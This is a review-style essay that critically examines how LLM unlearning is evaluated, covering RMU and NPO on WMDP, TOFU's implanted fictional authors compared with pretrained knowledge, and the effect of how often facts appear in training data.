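### Disrupting a field instead of removing facts

Hu and colleagues conclude that RMU disrupts a model's reasoning about the whole domain, wherever the model learned it. They have some stake in this explanation, because their own method does badly on WMDP, which they treat as outside its scope. A simpler possibility is that their method is too weak. But other teams have also found results that fit Hu and colleagues' explanation.

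In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with random samples of the biology texts in the forget set. A 5% sample lowered the WMDP score almost as much as the full set when training ran longer. Even 1% was enough after more than 70 passes through the sample. If RMU removed facts one by one, leaving out 95% of the texts should have spared most of the facts, unless the texts were extremely repetitive. The researchers trace the effect to a small set of keywords, which by themselves account for much of the unlearning. NPO showed the same pattern.

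The texts used for unlearning don't have to come from the benchmark. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only the name of a field. GPT-4o-mini listed ten subfields, drew up topics for readers from elementary school to PhD level, and wrote textbook chapters on them. The researchers used the 20,000 longest sentences as a forget set. With RMU on the model Mistral-7B, this set and the official texts each lowered biology accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9% and cybersecurity accuracy from 41.5% to 24.4%.

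The content of the texts still matters in some cases. On Llama 3 8B, unlearning with the official biology texts lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the synthetic textbook lowered it only to 49.2%. A cruder set, made by asking GPT-4o-mini for key facts about the field, had no effect on that model. Part of the difference between the official texts and the textbook may come from the team's choice of settings that best balanced forgetting against general ability. The textbook run kept general ability intact, while the official run lost some. The evidence favours the view that RMU mainly disrupts a field, but the size of the affected area seems to vary with the model and the texts.

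A low score can also come from damage far outside the field. Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral, using a cybersecurity forget set that another team had scraped from the web. The model's WMDP score fell to 27.0%, as intended, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.2% to 4.5%. Its score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam that unlearning studies often use to check for damage, didn't fall.

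Some of the questions are also poor targets for unlearning because they are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* uses the 20 harmless questions in its sample of 128 cybersecurity questions to calculate the score a good method should reach. If a model starts at 58%, a perfect method would reduce it to guessing (25%) on the 108 dangerous questions and leave it at 58% on the other 20, for an overall score of about 30%. A method that lowers the overall score to 25% has removed too much, but a paper that reports only the distance to chance level would rank it above the perfect method.

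Several teams have stopped using the official texts in their original form. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that the texts were difficult to use, especially for biology and for methods other than RMU, and used a language model to turn them into questions and answers. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* did something similar. Two papers may therefore report scores on the same WMDP questions after training on quite different material, so a difference in scores may come from the texts rather than the methods.

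Hu and colleagues still consider WMDP useful for measuring whether a model has capability in a hazardous domain, as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of how much of the forget set is gone. This seems right, and capability is what matters for safety. But the evidence of broad disruption strengthens the suspicion that CUT succeeds on the withheld biology questions because it is imprecise, and a WMDP score alone can't show whether another method disrupts a model as broadly.

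### Choosing an answer and writing one

Someone who wants help with a weapon would ask for an explanation, so a test in which the model writes its answer is closer to the real concern than a multiple-choice test. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the results both ways. A second model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. The researchers repeated this with three judges, two small language classifiers and GPT-4o-mini.

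| Method | First classifier | Larger classifier | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 72% | 62% |
| NPO | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| RMU | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| DPO | 24% | 26% | 25% |
| ELM | 38% | 40% | 31% |

DPO here trains the model to prefer a refusal over the original answer, and ELM trains it to write as it would if told to act as a novice. The methods rank in the same order under all three judges, so the differences aren't due to the peculiarities of one judge.

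NPO and RMU score almost the same on multiple-choice questions, at 28% and 27%, but RMU leaves eight times as many written answers correct. This gap may not mean that NPO removes knowledge more thoroughly, because a model that can't write sentences will fail any written test, whatever it knows. In the example that Fan and colleagues print, the NPO model repeats a meaningless fragment over and over, while the RMU model's reply is useless but consists of English words. The researchers also looked at the scores that the models give to each possible next word. They found that NPO had pushed all four answer letters down to a similar low level, while RMU had mostly changed their order.

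A check on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, makes the damage plain.

| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, written answers | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 14% | 45% |

RMU appears to forget slightly more by the first measure, and NPO by the second. Both models appear undamaged on MMLU, but the NPO model solves none of the school mathematics problems. Written answers on the hazardous topic are therefore informative only alongside written answers on a harmless topic. MMLU is a poor substitute for these because it is also multiple-choice.

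The written test may also depend on the multiple-choice options more than it seems to. In the printed example, the original model's "written" answer begins with a letter and repeats one of the four options word for word, which suggests that the prompt included them. Its 70% success rate is also close to the 71% that Zhu and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B on multiple choice. When O'Brien and colleagues tested a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, without showing the options, its score dropped from 72% to 46%. If Fan and colleagues' prompts included the options, a model could still have picked the longest one and copied it.

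## Invented facts compared with facts learned in pretraining

Several studies have compared removing implanted facts, such as those about TOFU's invented authors, with removing facts about real people and places that a model learned in pretraining. The implanted facts usually disappear faster, and removing them tends to do less harm to the model's general ability. Some of this difference, perhaps a lot of it, comes from how the experiments were designed.

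### How TOFU works

Maini and colleagues train a finished language model, either Llama-2-7B or the smaller Phi-1.5, for five passes over the 4,000 question-answer pairs about the invented authors. They check that the model has learned the facts using ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording a reply reproduces. Llama's score rises from 0.36 to 0.98 and Phi's from 0.44 to 0.87. The starting scores are well above zero, presumably because a model that knows nothing about an author can still repeat the name and guess the usual phrasing.

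They then apply an unlearning method to 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They judge the result against what they call the retain model, a fresh copy of the original model trained only on the remaining authors.

To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues compute a "truth ratio" for each forget-set question $q$:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

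Here $\tilde{a}$ is a rewording of the right answer, the five $\hat{a}_i$ are wrong answers in the same form, and the exponents adjust for answer length. The ratio is low if the model gives the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues use a rewording because training inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retain model's by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the forgetting score. A value above 0.05 means the test can't reliably distinguish the unlearned model from one that never learned the facts.

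A model can score at chance, WMDP's target, either because unlearning removed the dangerous knowledge or because it damaged the model more generally. TOFU's target is the behaviour of a retain model, which was never trained on the facts to be forgotten, so a method can miss the target by removing too little or too much. The retain model also shows how much other knowledge a perfect method would leave in place.

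Forgetting scores for different numbers of authors are not comparable, because the test is more sensitive when it uses more questions. Maini and colleagues tested a model trained on all 200 authors, with no unlearning. The p-value was about 0.0005 when the forget set had 2 authors (40 questions) and about $10^{-19}$ when it had 20 (400 questions), although the model had learned the authors equally well in both cases.

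The original Llama-2 never saw any of the invented authors, yet it scores only 0.003 on the 20-author set, which by the usual threshold fails a test of never having learned them. This is probably because the retain model has learned about 180 other invented authors and a style of answering questions about them, and the original model hasn't. Success on TOFU therefore means resembling a model that went through most of the same extra training, which is slightly different from lacking the facts. A model that writes gibberish can also pass, because it gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so Maini and colleagues also report a measure of the model's remaining abilities.

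Maini and colleagues had difficulty removing invented facts with the first four methods they tried. None of the methods reached 0.05 on the 2-author set, and on the larger sets the models that forgot well became unusable. They describe the restriction to facts learned in fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) as a limitation "by design", since it means that experiments need little compute and the source of the knowledge is certain.

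### Real faces and landmarks against invented ones

Later benchmarks, including most of those for vision-language models (which answer questions about pictures), copied this design. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier vision-language benchmarks, six of which implant the knowledge before removing it. The paper's own benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models already know.

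For a direct comparison, the researchers added 40 fictitious people from an existing benchmark and 40 fictitious landmarks. The landmarks had generated pictures and invented details such as a location and a completion date. The researchers taught these concepts to two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, then compared the removal of invented people with that of real people, and the removal of invented landmarks with that of real ones.

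Under NPO with identical training settings, scores on the implanted concepts dropped sharply within the first pass over the forget set, while scores on the real concepts fell much more slowly. This happened on both models. Chew and colleagues present the results as curves of scores relative to each model's score before unlearning.

Results with NPO may exaggerate the contrast between invented facts and facts learned in pretraining. NPO came last of nine methods in the main tests on real concepts, with settings tuned for each method. On LLaVA, it lowered scores on questions with pictures by only 16%, while gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, lowered them by 93%. Existing methods can therefore suppress a good deal of pretrained knowledge, though gradient difference also substantially damaged what the model should have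 kept.

The gap between implanted and real concepts is smaller when Chew and colleagues average over eight methods than under NPO alone. They explain that some methods remove hardly anything, while others make the whole model collapse. Implanted and pretrained knowledge can't differ much under either kind of failure, so including these methods brings the two average curves closer together. The average gap is still in the same direction, but its size under NPO is a poor guide to its size under other methods.

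The comparison also measures the speed of forgetting at only one setting. A developer who finds that pretrained knowledge fades slowly can train for longer or raise the learning rate. Chew and colleagues show that one method can look better than another at a shared setting but worse at a different one, and the same could be true of two kinds of knowledge. A more useful comparison would measure how much each removal has damaged the model by the time the target knowledge is gone.

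The curves also cover only questions with pictures. A model can lose the link between a face and a name while keeping the facts about the person. RMU did almost exactly this to Qwen. Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about real concepts fell from 89% to 2% when the question came with a picture, but only from 86% to 84% when the question gave the name in text. The slower decline for real faces might therefore partly reflect how strongly the model links them to names. Hazardous knowledge is mostly text, so the facts matter more than the recognition.

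Chew and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Implanted facts are fairly isolated, and most unlearning methods are a kind of training in reverse, which suits facts that recent training added. For an implanted fact, the original model's weights are a known set that lacks the fact and has lost nothing else. No such set is known for a pretrained fact, and the paper proves that, under strong assumptions, removing a pretrained fact must also remove some other knowledge.

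The pairs match in subject but differ in other ways. Real landmarks are famous, so they differ from the fictitious ones in how often the model saw them as well as in when it learned them. The real pictures come from the internet, while the pictures of fictitious landmarks are generated and may be more uniform. Chew and colleagues also did both the teaching and the unlearning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They warn that training all the weights might give different results.

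### Damage to general ability

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) did measure the damage in an earlier experiment, *PULSE*. They used LLaVA-1.5-13B, a larger version of one of these models. They taught it facts about 100 fictional people and then removed the facts about 50 of them. To test pretrained knowledge, they chose 45 celebrities the model knew well from a set of 153 and removed what it knew about 20 of the 45. There were ten questions about each person, half with a photograph and half in text alone. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs, and NPO.

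Accuracy on the targets fell for both groups, but removing the celebrities did much more damage to the model's general visual abilities. On MMBench, which tests abilities such as recognising objects and reading charts, the model lost more than 90% of its original score after the celebrities were removed, compared with at most about 10% after the fictional people were removed. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining ties a celebrity to many other people and things, which makes it hard to remove only that person.

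The group sizes don't easily explain this, since removing 20 people should do less damage than removing 50. The choice of which weights to update might explain some of it. Kawakami and colleagues say they used LoRA for the fictional people but don't mention it for the celebrities. If they updated all the weights for the celebrities, wider damage would be unsurprising.

Another of their results shows how much this sort of choice can matter. In what appears to be the experiment on fictional people, they ran gradient ascent on the same people but varied which parts of the model they updated. When they updated the language model together with the component that feeds it images, the MMBench score fell from 75.1 to 71.1, a loss of 5%. When they updated the language model alone, it fell to 48.8, a loss of 35%. A loss of over 90% is still much larger, so a fully matched experiment would probably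 also find a real difference, but perhaps a smaller one.

The small loss on MMBench also makes the removal of fictional people look more precise than it was. In the run that ended at 71.1 on MMBench, accuracy on text questions fell from 76.8% to 35.2% for the people the model was supposed to forget and to 29.2% for the fictional people it was supposed to keep, so the method removed the implanted material more or less indiscriminately. Removing implanted facts in a single step did little damage to the model's general ability, but when the researchers removed the 50 people in five batches of ten, the model had lost nearly all of that ability by the end.

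### Answers that remain after unlearning

In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied text-only models, comparing TOFU with RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. They drew 50 answers to each question from an unlearned model and kept the one closest to the reference answer, again measured by ROUGE. This best answer scored around 0.60 on TOFU and often above 0.80 on RWKU. They conclude from this that pretrained knowledge is difficult to remove fully.

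The TOFU figure is a loose summary of nine unlearned models, whose best answers scored from 0.36 to 0.79, with an average of 0.58. Chen and colleagues also used different base models for the two benchmarks, Llama-2 for TOFU and the newer Llama-3 and Phi-3 for RWKU. The closest comparison in their results is NPO applied to ten people in each benchmark.

| | Single answer, before | Single answer, after NPO | Best of 50, before | Best of 50, after NPO |
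|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10 invented authors (Llama-2) | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| RWKU, 10 famous people (Llama-3) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

NPO removed nothing about the famous people that these scores can detect, and the single-answer score even rose. On Phi-3, that score rose for all twelve combinations of method and forget-set size. The high scores on RWKU therefore come largely from models that had hardly unlearned anything. They show that the methods, at these settings, failed on famous people, but they are much weaker evidence about what would remain after a removal that seemed to work.

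In one run, gradient ascent on 30 famous people lowered Llama-3's single-answer score to 0.27, and the best of 50 answers then scored 0.57, almost the same as the TOFU average of 0.60. This is only one run, and the method often damages the whole model, but the result suggests that the gap between 0.60 and 0.80 may mostly reflect whether the unlearning worked. The 0.60 is also hard to interpret, because the best of 50 guesses will partly match the reference by luck, and Chen and colleagues report no score for a model that was never trained on TOFU's invented authors.

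### Having the text that taught the facts

Chen and colleagues note that the implanted facts in their comparison might have been easier to remove either because they were implanted or because the researchers knew exactly what to remove. In TOFU, whoever does the unlearning has all the data that taught the model its facts, including the exact questions and answers. For the famous people, Chen and colleagues trained on biographies, which cover the same lives but aren't the documents the model learned from. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, deliberately assume that neither the original forget-set text nor a retain set is available.

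The experiments on vision-language models probably share this problem. Researchers supply all the examples of an invented landmark, but for a real one they have to collect new photographs and write new questions.

Hazardous knowledge is much more like knowledge about the famous people in this respect. A developer may still have the whole pretraining collection, but would have to find every passage that contributed to the dangerous knowledge, and an outside researcher usually can't search the collection at all. This can affect results a lot. The method of Hu and colleagues cut the probability of the right answers on TOFU to about 0.06, but it had little effect on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, probably because the forget texts omit most of the answers.

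An experimenter could separate the two explanations by implanting facts with one set of documents and removing them with another. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) varies the implanting step by teaching models identical facts about made-up people in different wordings and groupings. Facts taught through several paraphrases were easier to unlearn than facts taught through one description. Unlearning was also easier when a passage didn't mix facts to forget with facts to keep.

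How easily an implanted fact can be removed therefore depends on how it was implanted, and two benchmarks of invented people could disagree for this reason alone. The findings also suggest conflicting predictions for pretrained knowledge. A textbook fact appears in many wordings, which should make it easier to remove, but nearly always alongside facts worth keeping, which should make it harder.

At least one method reportedly works on both kinds of knowledge. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) describes a technique that generates its own unlearning material, in the form of links between pairs of things. After testing it on pretrained concepts, the researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 invented authors from TOFU and removed them one at a time. They report effective removal in both settings and, on TOFU, less damage to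 other knowledge than rival methods caused. This result fits the view that access to the original text explains part of the gap, because a method that doesn't depend on that text gains no advantage from having it. The result doesn't show that the method removed equal amounts of knowledge in the two settings.

### What implanting does to the model

Training a model on 200 invented authors also affects how it answers other questions. Hu and colleagues report that, before any unlearning, a TOFU model gave correct answers an average probability of only 0.07 on questions about real authors and 0.02 on questions about world facts. They argue that the extra training pushed the model towards the style of the fictitious biographies and displaced what it already knew.

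They give no scores for the model before implanting, so the size of the drop is unknown. The loss may also be smaller than the probabilities suggest, because the model's written answers still score 0.91 and 0.90 for overlap with the reference answers. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences will give a bare name a low probability even if the name would appear later in its sentence. If that happened here, the extra training changed the form of the answers more than the model's knowledge.

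Implanting invented facts distorts the measurement of how much other knowledge a model loses in unlearning. After Hu and colleagues used their method to remove 20 invented authors, the probability of the right answers rose to 0.25 for real authors and 0.11 for world facts, and TOFU's overall score for retained ability rose from 0.63 to 0.66. These scores probably rose because unlearning undid some of the side effects of implanting. A method that also damaged real knowledge could therefore show no net loss on TOFU, but the damage would be visible on a model with nothing implanted.

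Fan and colleagues found that the implanting stage also makes models worse at following instructions. Instruction-following scores dropped substantially after this stage of TOFU and of MUSE, a benchmark that teaches models news articles or chapters of Harry Potter, before any unlearning took place. This was one of their reasons for using WMDP instead.

Implanting may also make a model more fragile. Chen and colleagues noticed that gradient ascent produced incoherent text more readily on TOFU than on RWKU, and they suspect that two rounds of extra training make the model less stable. If so, TOFU would overstate how much unlearning real knowledge damages what the model should retain, which is the opposite of what Kawakami and colleagues found. However, unlearning had little effect in many of the RWKU runs, so it had less chance to do damage.

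Implanted facts are also unusually narrow. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on its invented authors in one language at a time. Before unlearning, the model scored between 82 and 99 out of 100 on forget-set questions in the training language, but only between 4 and 16 in the others. Part of this gap came from difficulty producing the answer in another language, since an English-trained model asked in German scored 61 points higher when told to reply in English. Even so, an implanted fact seems to be available mainly in the form in which the model learned it. A fact from pretraining may be available in many forms, and a removal method would have to deal with all of them.

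### Which kinds of prediction the studies test

Most of this evidence is about how much a model forgets. It suggests that a method that works well on invented authors would work less well on well-known real people and places, at least if the method works by training in reverse. No single correction factor would account for the difference, because it varies with the method, the settings and the text available.

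Kawakami and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of how much unlearning harms the abilities a model should retain, and their result agrees in direction with the other evidence. The size of the difference they found is doubtful because the comparison left some details unmatched. TOFU's own figures for retained ability are hard to interpret because implanting the invented facts has side effects.

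The matched experiments weren't designed to test whether method rankings carry over, although Chew and colleagues found a different order of methods from earlier benchmarks. The experiments also didn't test durability. Sampling 50 answers shows whether a model that gives one wrong answer can still give the right one, but not whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

None of these comparisons used hazardous material. Their real-world targets were celebrities, landmarks, car brands and fruits, which resemble hazardous biology in that the model learned about them in pretraining. But hazardous biology is a field of science rather than a single named target like a celebrity. RMU brought accuracy on the public WMDP biology questions close to chance, so not every method fails on pretrained knowledge. For a method that does well on invented authors, performance on dangerous biology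 still has to be inferred from results on harmless real-world targets such as celebrities.

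## How often the knowledge appeared in the training data

Real facts about celebrities may still be a poor stand-in for specialist science, because they usually appear far more often in a language model's training data. Krishnan and colleagues found that facts which appear often in that data are harder to unlearn than rare ones. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, tests on invented facts would overstate how well unlearning works, and tests on famous people might understate it. The size of either error is unknown, partly because nobody seems to have published a count of how often hazardous facts appear in training data.

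### Biographies at two frequencies

Krishnan and colleagues first trained small models from scratch to control how often each fact appeared. They invented 10,000 people and gave each a random birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They used templates to write a six-sentence biography and six question-answer pairs for each person. They then trained four models on this material, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights, all built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

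Half of the people formed the retain group. The rest formed three groups of about equal size: a high-count group, a low-count group and a group for measuring side effects. The high-count biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. The training data included every biography but questions only about the retain group. The models learned from these questions how to answer questions in general, and by the end of training they scored about 80% on questions about the other three groups.

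This comparison isolates the effect of frequency better than comparisons between TOFU's invented authors and real celebrities, which differ in when the model learned about them as well as how often. Here all the people are invented, and the models learned about them in the same training run from the same kind of text.

To unlearn one attribute, such as the employer, the researchers trained on the relevant question-answer pairs for either the high-count or the low-count group, without the biographies. They then tested each model by asking it the questions and by giving it the beginning of a biography to see whether it filled in the right employer.

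In the case the paper describes most fully, the 20-million-weight model was made to forget employers. Its score on the questions fell well below 20% for both groups, but when it completed biographies, it kept about 20 points more for the high-count group than for the low-count group. A researcher who only asked questions would have concluded that frequency made no difference.

Unlearning also damaged the model's ability to answer questions, which accounts for some of the drop in question scores. For people the model was not supposed to forget, unlearning lowered scores by 25% on questions but only 10% on biography completion.

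Gradient ascent and SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO, both gave this pattern. Refusal training did not, because it left biography completion above 98% for both groups, with almost no drop for frequency to affect. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the models simply memorised "I don't know", a sentence absent from their training data, as the reply to these questions.

The frequency effect appeared at all four model sizes. Under gradient ascent, the larger models also lost more of their ability to answer the questions while keeping more of the biographies. If this trend continues, tests that use only questions will become more misleading as models grow. But the largest of these models is about a thirtieth the size of the 7-billion-weight models in most unlearning studies, so extending the trend to that size is a long extrapolation.

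The low-count people were also not very rare. Training made 100 passes through the data, so each of their biographies appeared at least 100 times. The experiment therefore compares facts that appeared often with facts that appeared very often, and a fact that appeared only a few times might behave differently.

### Counting facts in a real training corpus

Krishnan and colleagues then used OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining text, Dolma, is public. They used three sets of facts: countries and their capitals, books and their authors, and a mixed set of general facts from Wikipedia. They counted how often the two halves of each fact occurred close together in Dolma, using a search tool for very large text collections. They ignored the text later used to train the model to follow instructions, because the counts from Dolma are so much larger.

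They sorted each set by count into three equal buckets. They unlearned up to 100 facts at a time from the high or the low bucket and used the middle bucket as the retain set.

| Facts | Median count, low bucket | Median count, high bucket | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| General facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

The buckets' median counts differ by a factor of at least 100, though individual facts in different buckets can be closer. What counts as "low" also depends on the kind of fact. A typical low-count capital appears about 40 times as often as a typical low-count book author.

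Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent and low-count facts at points where unlearning had done about the same damage to the model's other abilities. Scores on questions about frequent facts usually fell less. Where they fell as far, the model still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false test of the same facts. The researchers report that scores for low-count facts fell further on both tests in all their experiments, which this time included refusal training.

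These results appear as curves with few numbers, so it is hard to say how large the effect is. The effect seems least clear for book authors, where the notes on some of the charts mention a difference on only one of the two tests. Book authors also have the smallest gap in frequency, so a weaker effect there would make sense.

The counts are rough. The low-count group for books includes Shakespeare's authorship of *Othello*, with 128 matches, presumably because the search used the play's full formal title, which people rarely write out. Errors like this put well-known facts in the low-count group, which would normally make the measured effect of frequency smaller than the real one. Other counts are probably too high. "Canada" and "North America" occur together more than 6 million times, but many of those passages probably don't state that Canada is part of North America. *LMEnt* (2025), a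 set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge to its pretraining data, counts mentions of a person or thing however the text words them, which is more accurate than matching strings.

### Why a written answer and a true-or-false answer can disagree

The two tests give different results partly because of what unlearning trains against. Gradient ascent and SimNPO lower the probability of the answer's words when they follow the question. In the true-or-false test, the prompt already contains both the question and the answer, and the model only has to add "True" or "False". Unlearning never penalised either word in that position. Recognising a right answer is also easier than producing one. The biography-completion test also uses a form of text that the unlearning step left out.

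The effect of unlearning spread from the questions to these other forms for rare facts, but less so for frequent ones. Krishnan and colleagues expected frequent facts to be harder to remove because the model's "belief" in them is stronger. Another possible reason is that a model trained on thousands of passages containing a fact can retrieve it in many ways, and training against one leaves the others intact. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

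The score of 99% probably overstates how much knowledge survived. As the paper describes it, the test paired every question with its correct answer, so a model that always chose "True" would have scored 100%. One of the worked examples in the prompt, on whether sharks are mammals, marks the correct answer as false. Neither flaw explains why rare facts fell further than frequent ones, because the test used the same prompt for both.

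Tests of the model's other abilities showed a similar split. Its scores on short versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks held up even when it had become much worse at writing answers to ordinary questions. Fan and colleagues' results on WMDP had the same problem.

How well unlearning appears to transfer from a rare stand-in to a frequent target can depend on the test. In the GPT-2 experiment, forgetting appeared to carry over almost perfectly from people who were rare in the training data to people who were frequent when tested with the questions, but there was a 20-point gap when tested with the biographies.

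### Memorisation and variety of contexts

Frequency is easy to confuse with memorisation, which has a precise definition for image classifiers. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use the following score for a training example $i$ with picture $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

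Here $f$ is a model trained with or without the example. The score is high when the model gets the picture right only if it trained on that picture, which is typical of odd or mislabelled examples. Zhao and colleagues found that most unlearning methods did worse on forget sets with higher memorisation scores.

This result only seems to contradict the finding about frequency, because the studies define success differently. Zhao and colleagues want the unlearned model to match one retrained without the forget set. If a thousand documents state a fact, retraining without one of them changes almost nothing, so that document has a memorisation score near zero and should be easy to unlearn. A safety engineer wants the fact itself gone, which is hard because the other 999 documents also state it. A method's record on memorised examples is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on widely repeated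 knowledge.

Krishnan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that passages a language model has memorised word for word are also hard to unlearn. They say they study the intermediate case of facts that appear often in the training data but that the model has not necessarily memorised.

Frequent facts also tend to appear in more varied wordings. Krishnan and colleagues used new templates each time they repeated the high-count biographies, so their experiment changed the number of wordings along with the number of repetitions. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* found that implanted facts were easier to unlearn when the model had learned them from several paraphrases. If that also applied here, the extra wordings made the high-count group easier to unlearn, and the effect of repetition alone is larger than 20 points. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ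 so much.

Frequent facts usually also have more connections to other knowledge, and the evidence on how these connections affect unlearning is mixed. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and United States senators by how many well-connected names each question mentions. Before unlearning, four language models were more likely to answer high-scoring questions correctly, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After an unlearning method that retrains the model on generic replacement text, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on the retain set, they turned negative, between -0.14 and -0.25, so the models were slightly less likely to answer high-scoring questions correctly.

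This is a reason to doubt that popular knowledge is always harder to remove. But a correlation of -0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the answers, and the score depends on the question's wording, not on how often the fact appears in the training data. Krishnan and colleagues counted occurrences of the facts themselves, so their result is better evidence about frequency.

Difficulty also varies among facts with the same frequency. TOFU's invented authors are all absent from pretraining, and each appears equally often in the data used to teach the model about them. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) describes a way to select sets of these facts that are easier or harder to unlearn than TOFU's standard forget set. Under the same settings, the model forgot less of the hard sets and lost more of its other knowledge. Matching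 a stand-in to hazardous knowledge by frequency alone would therefore leave a good deal of the difference in difficulty unexplained.

### How common hazardous text is

To place hazardous knowledge on this scale, someone would have to count hazardous facts in a training corpus, as Krishnan and colleagues did for capitals. The available figures don't include such a count.

General surveys of harmful web text use categories too broad to show how often dangerous knowledge appears. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) classified 3 million web pages from three common sources of training data. In Common Crawl, the least filtered source, 4.1% of the pages were toxic. More than half of those were sexual content, and illegal activities of every kind made up 0.82% of all pages. Dual-use science (research with both peaceful and harmful uses) would be hard to find in such a breakdown, since most of it looks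 like ordinary scientific writing.

The closest thing to a direct count is for chemistry. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion tokens from the training data of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. They searched the index for 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical weapons. At least one of the terms appeared in about 2.96 million English documents and about 1.5 million documents in seven other European languages.

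Most of these documents are probably harmless. The list includes glycerine, a common ingredient of soap, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that the counts are highest for well-known substances, which mostly appear in text that isn't about making weapons. Counts of the rarer terms with a clear link to weapons would be more informative. These terms also appear in substantial numbers outside English, so a count of English text alone would be too low. But a document can name a substance without saying anything dangerous about it.

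For biology, the keyword stage of the filter that O'Brien and colleagues applied to their training data flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. This is not a count of hazardous documents, because the researchers designed the filter to miss as little as possible and accepted many false alarms. The keyword stage flagged any document with two of 6,178 keywords, which a language model drew up from research papers. The list includes terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

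O'Brien and colleagues report that 44% to 58% of the flagged documents in their tests were on target. The share must be much lower on the web, because more than a third of the documents in the test with the 44% figure were about the target topics, and such documents are far rarer in ordinary web text. The researchers also used a language model to label about 75,000 flagged web pages, and it labeled only 8,538 (11%) as on target. If the same rate held across the 8.42% of the corpus that was flagged, about 1% of the corpus would be on target. Their most permissive filter removed 0.94% of the corpus, taking out a flagged document only if a trained classifier gave it more than a 50% chance of being on target. The classifier was trained partly on the language model's labels, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

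Even the 1% figure counts documents near the subject, most of them ordinary virology and medicine. One version of the filter that used the classifier also wrongly removed a news report on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament, apparently because both mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues say their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

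A count of documents would also not measure how often any single fact appears. Four million documents on the target topic, roughly 1% of this corpus, could repeat the same few facts or each contain a different one. Unlearning depends on how often the training data contains the particular facts that someone wants to remove.

Test scores are only weak evidence of how often a fact appeared in the training data. The models' good scores on the withheld WMDP questions suggest that those facts are not extremely rare. But the GPT-2 models ended up with similar scores on people whose biographies differed tenfold in frequency, so similar scores don't imply similar frequencies.

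A company with its own training data could privately count how often each hazardous fact appears in it. Publishing only the overall distribution of those counts would be safer, since a list of hazardous facts and the documents that contain them would help someone find the material.

### Which way the error would run

Nobody has measured how frequency affects the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, so this paragraph draws inferences from harmless facts. The fictitious writers in TOFU never appear in pretraining data, while *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes knowledge about the famous people in RWKU as "broadly present" in pretrained models. Common objects, the usual stand-ins for image models, must also appear very often. Specialist hazardous knowledge may lie between these extremes. Models can answer questions about it, so it isn't absent from the data, but few specialist findings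 can appear as often as a film star's name.

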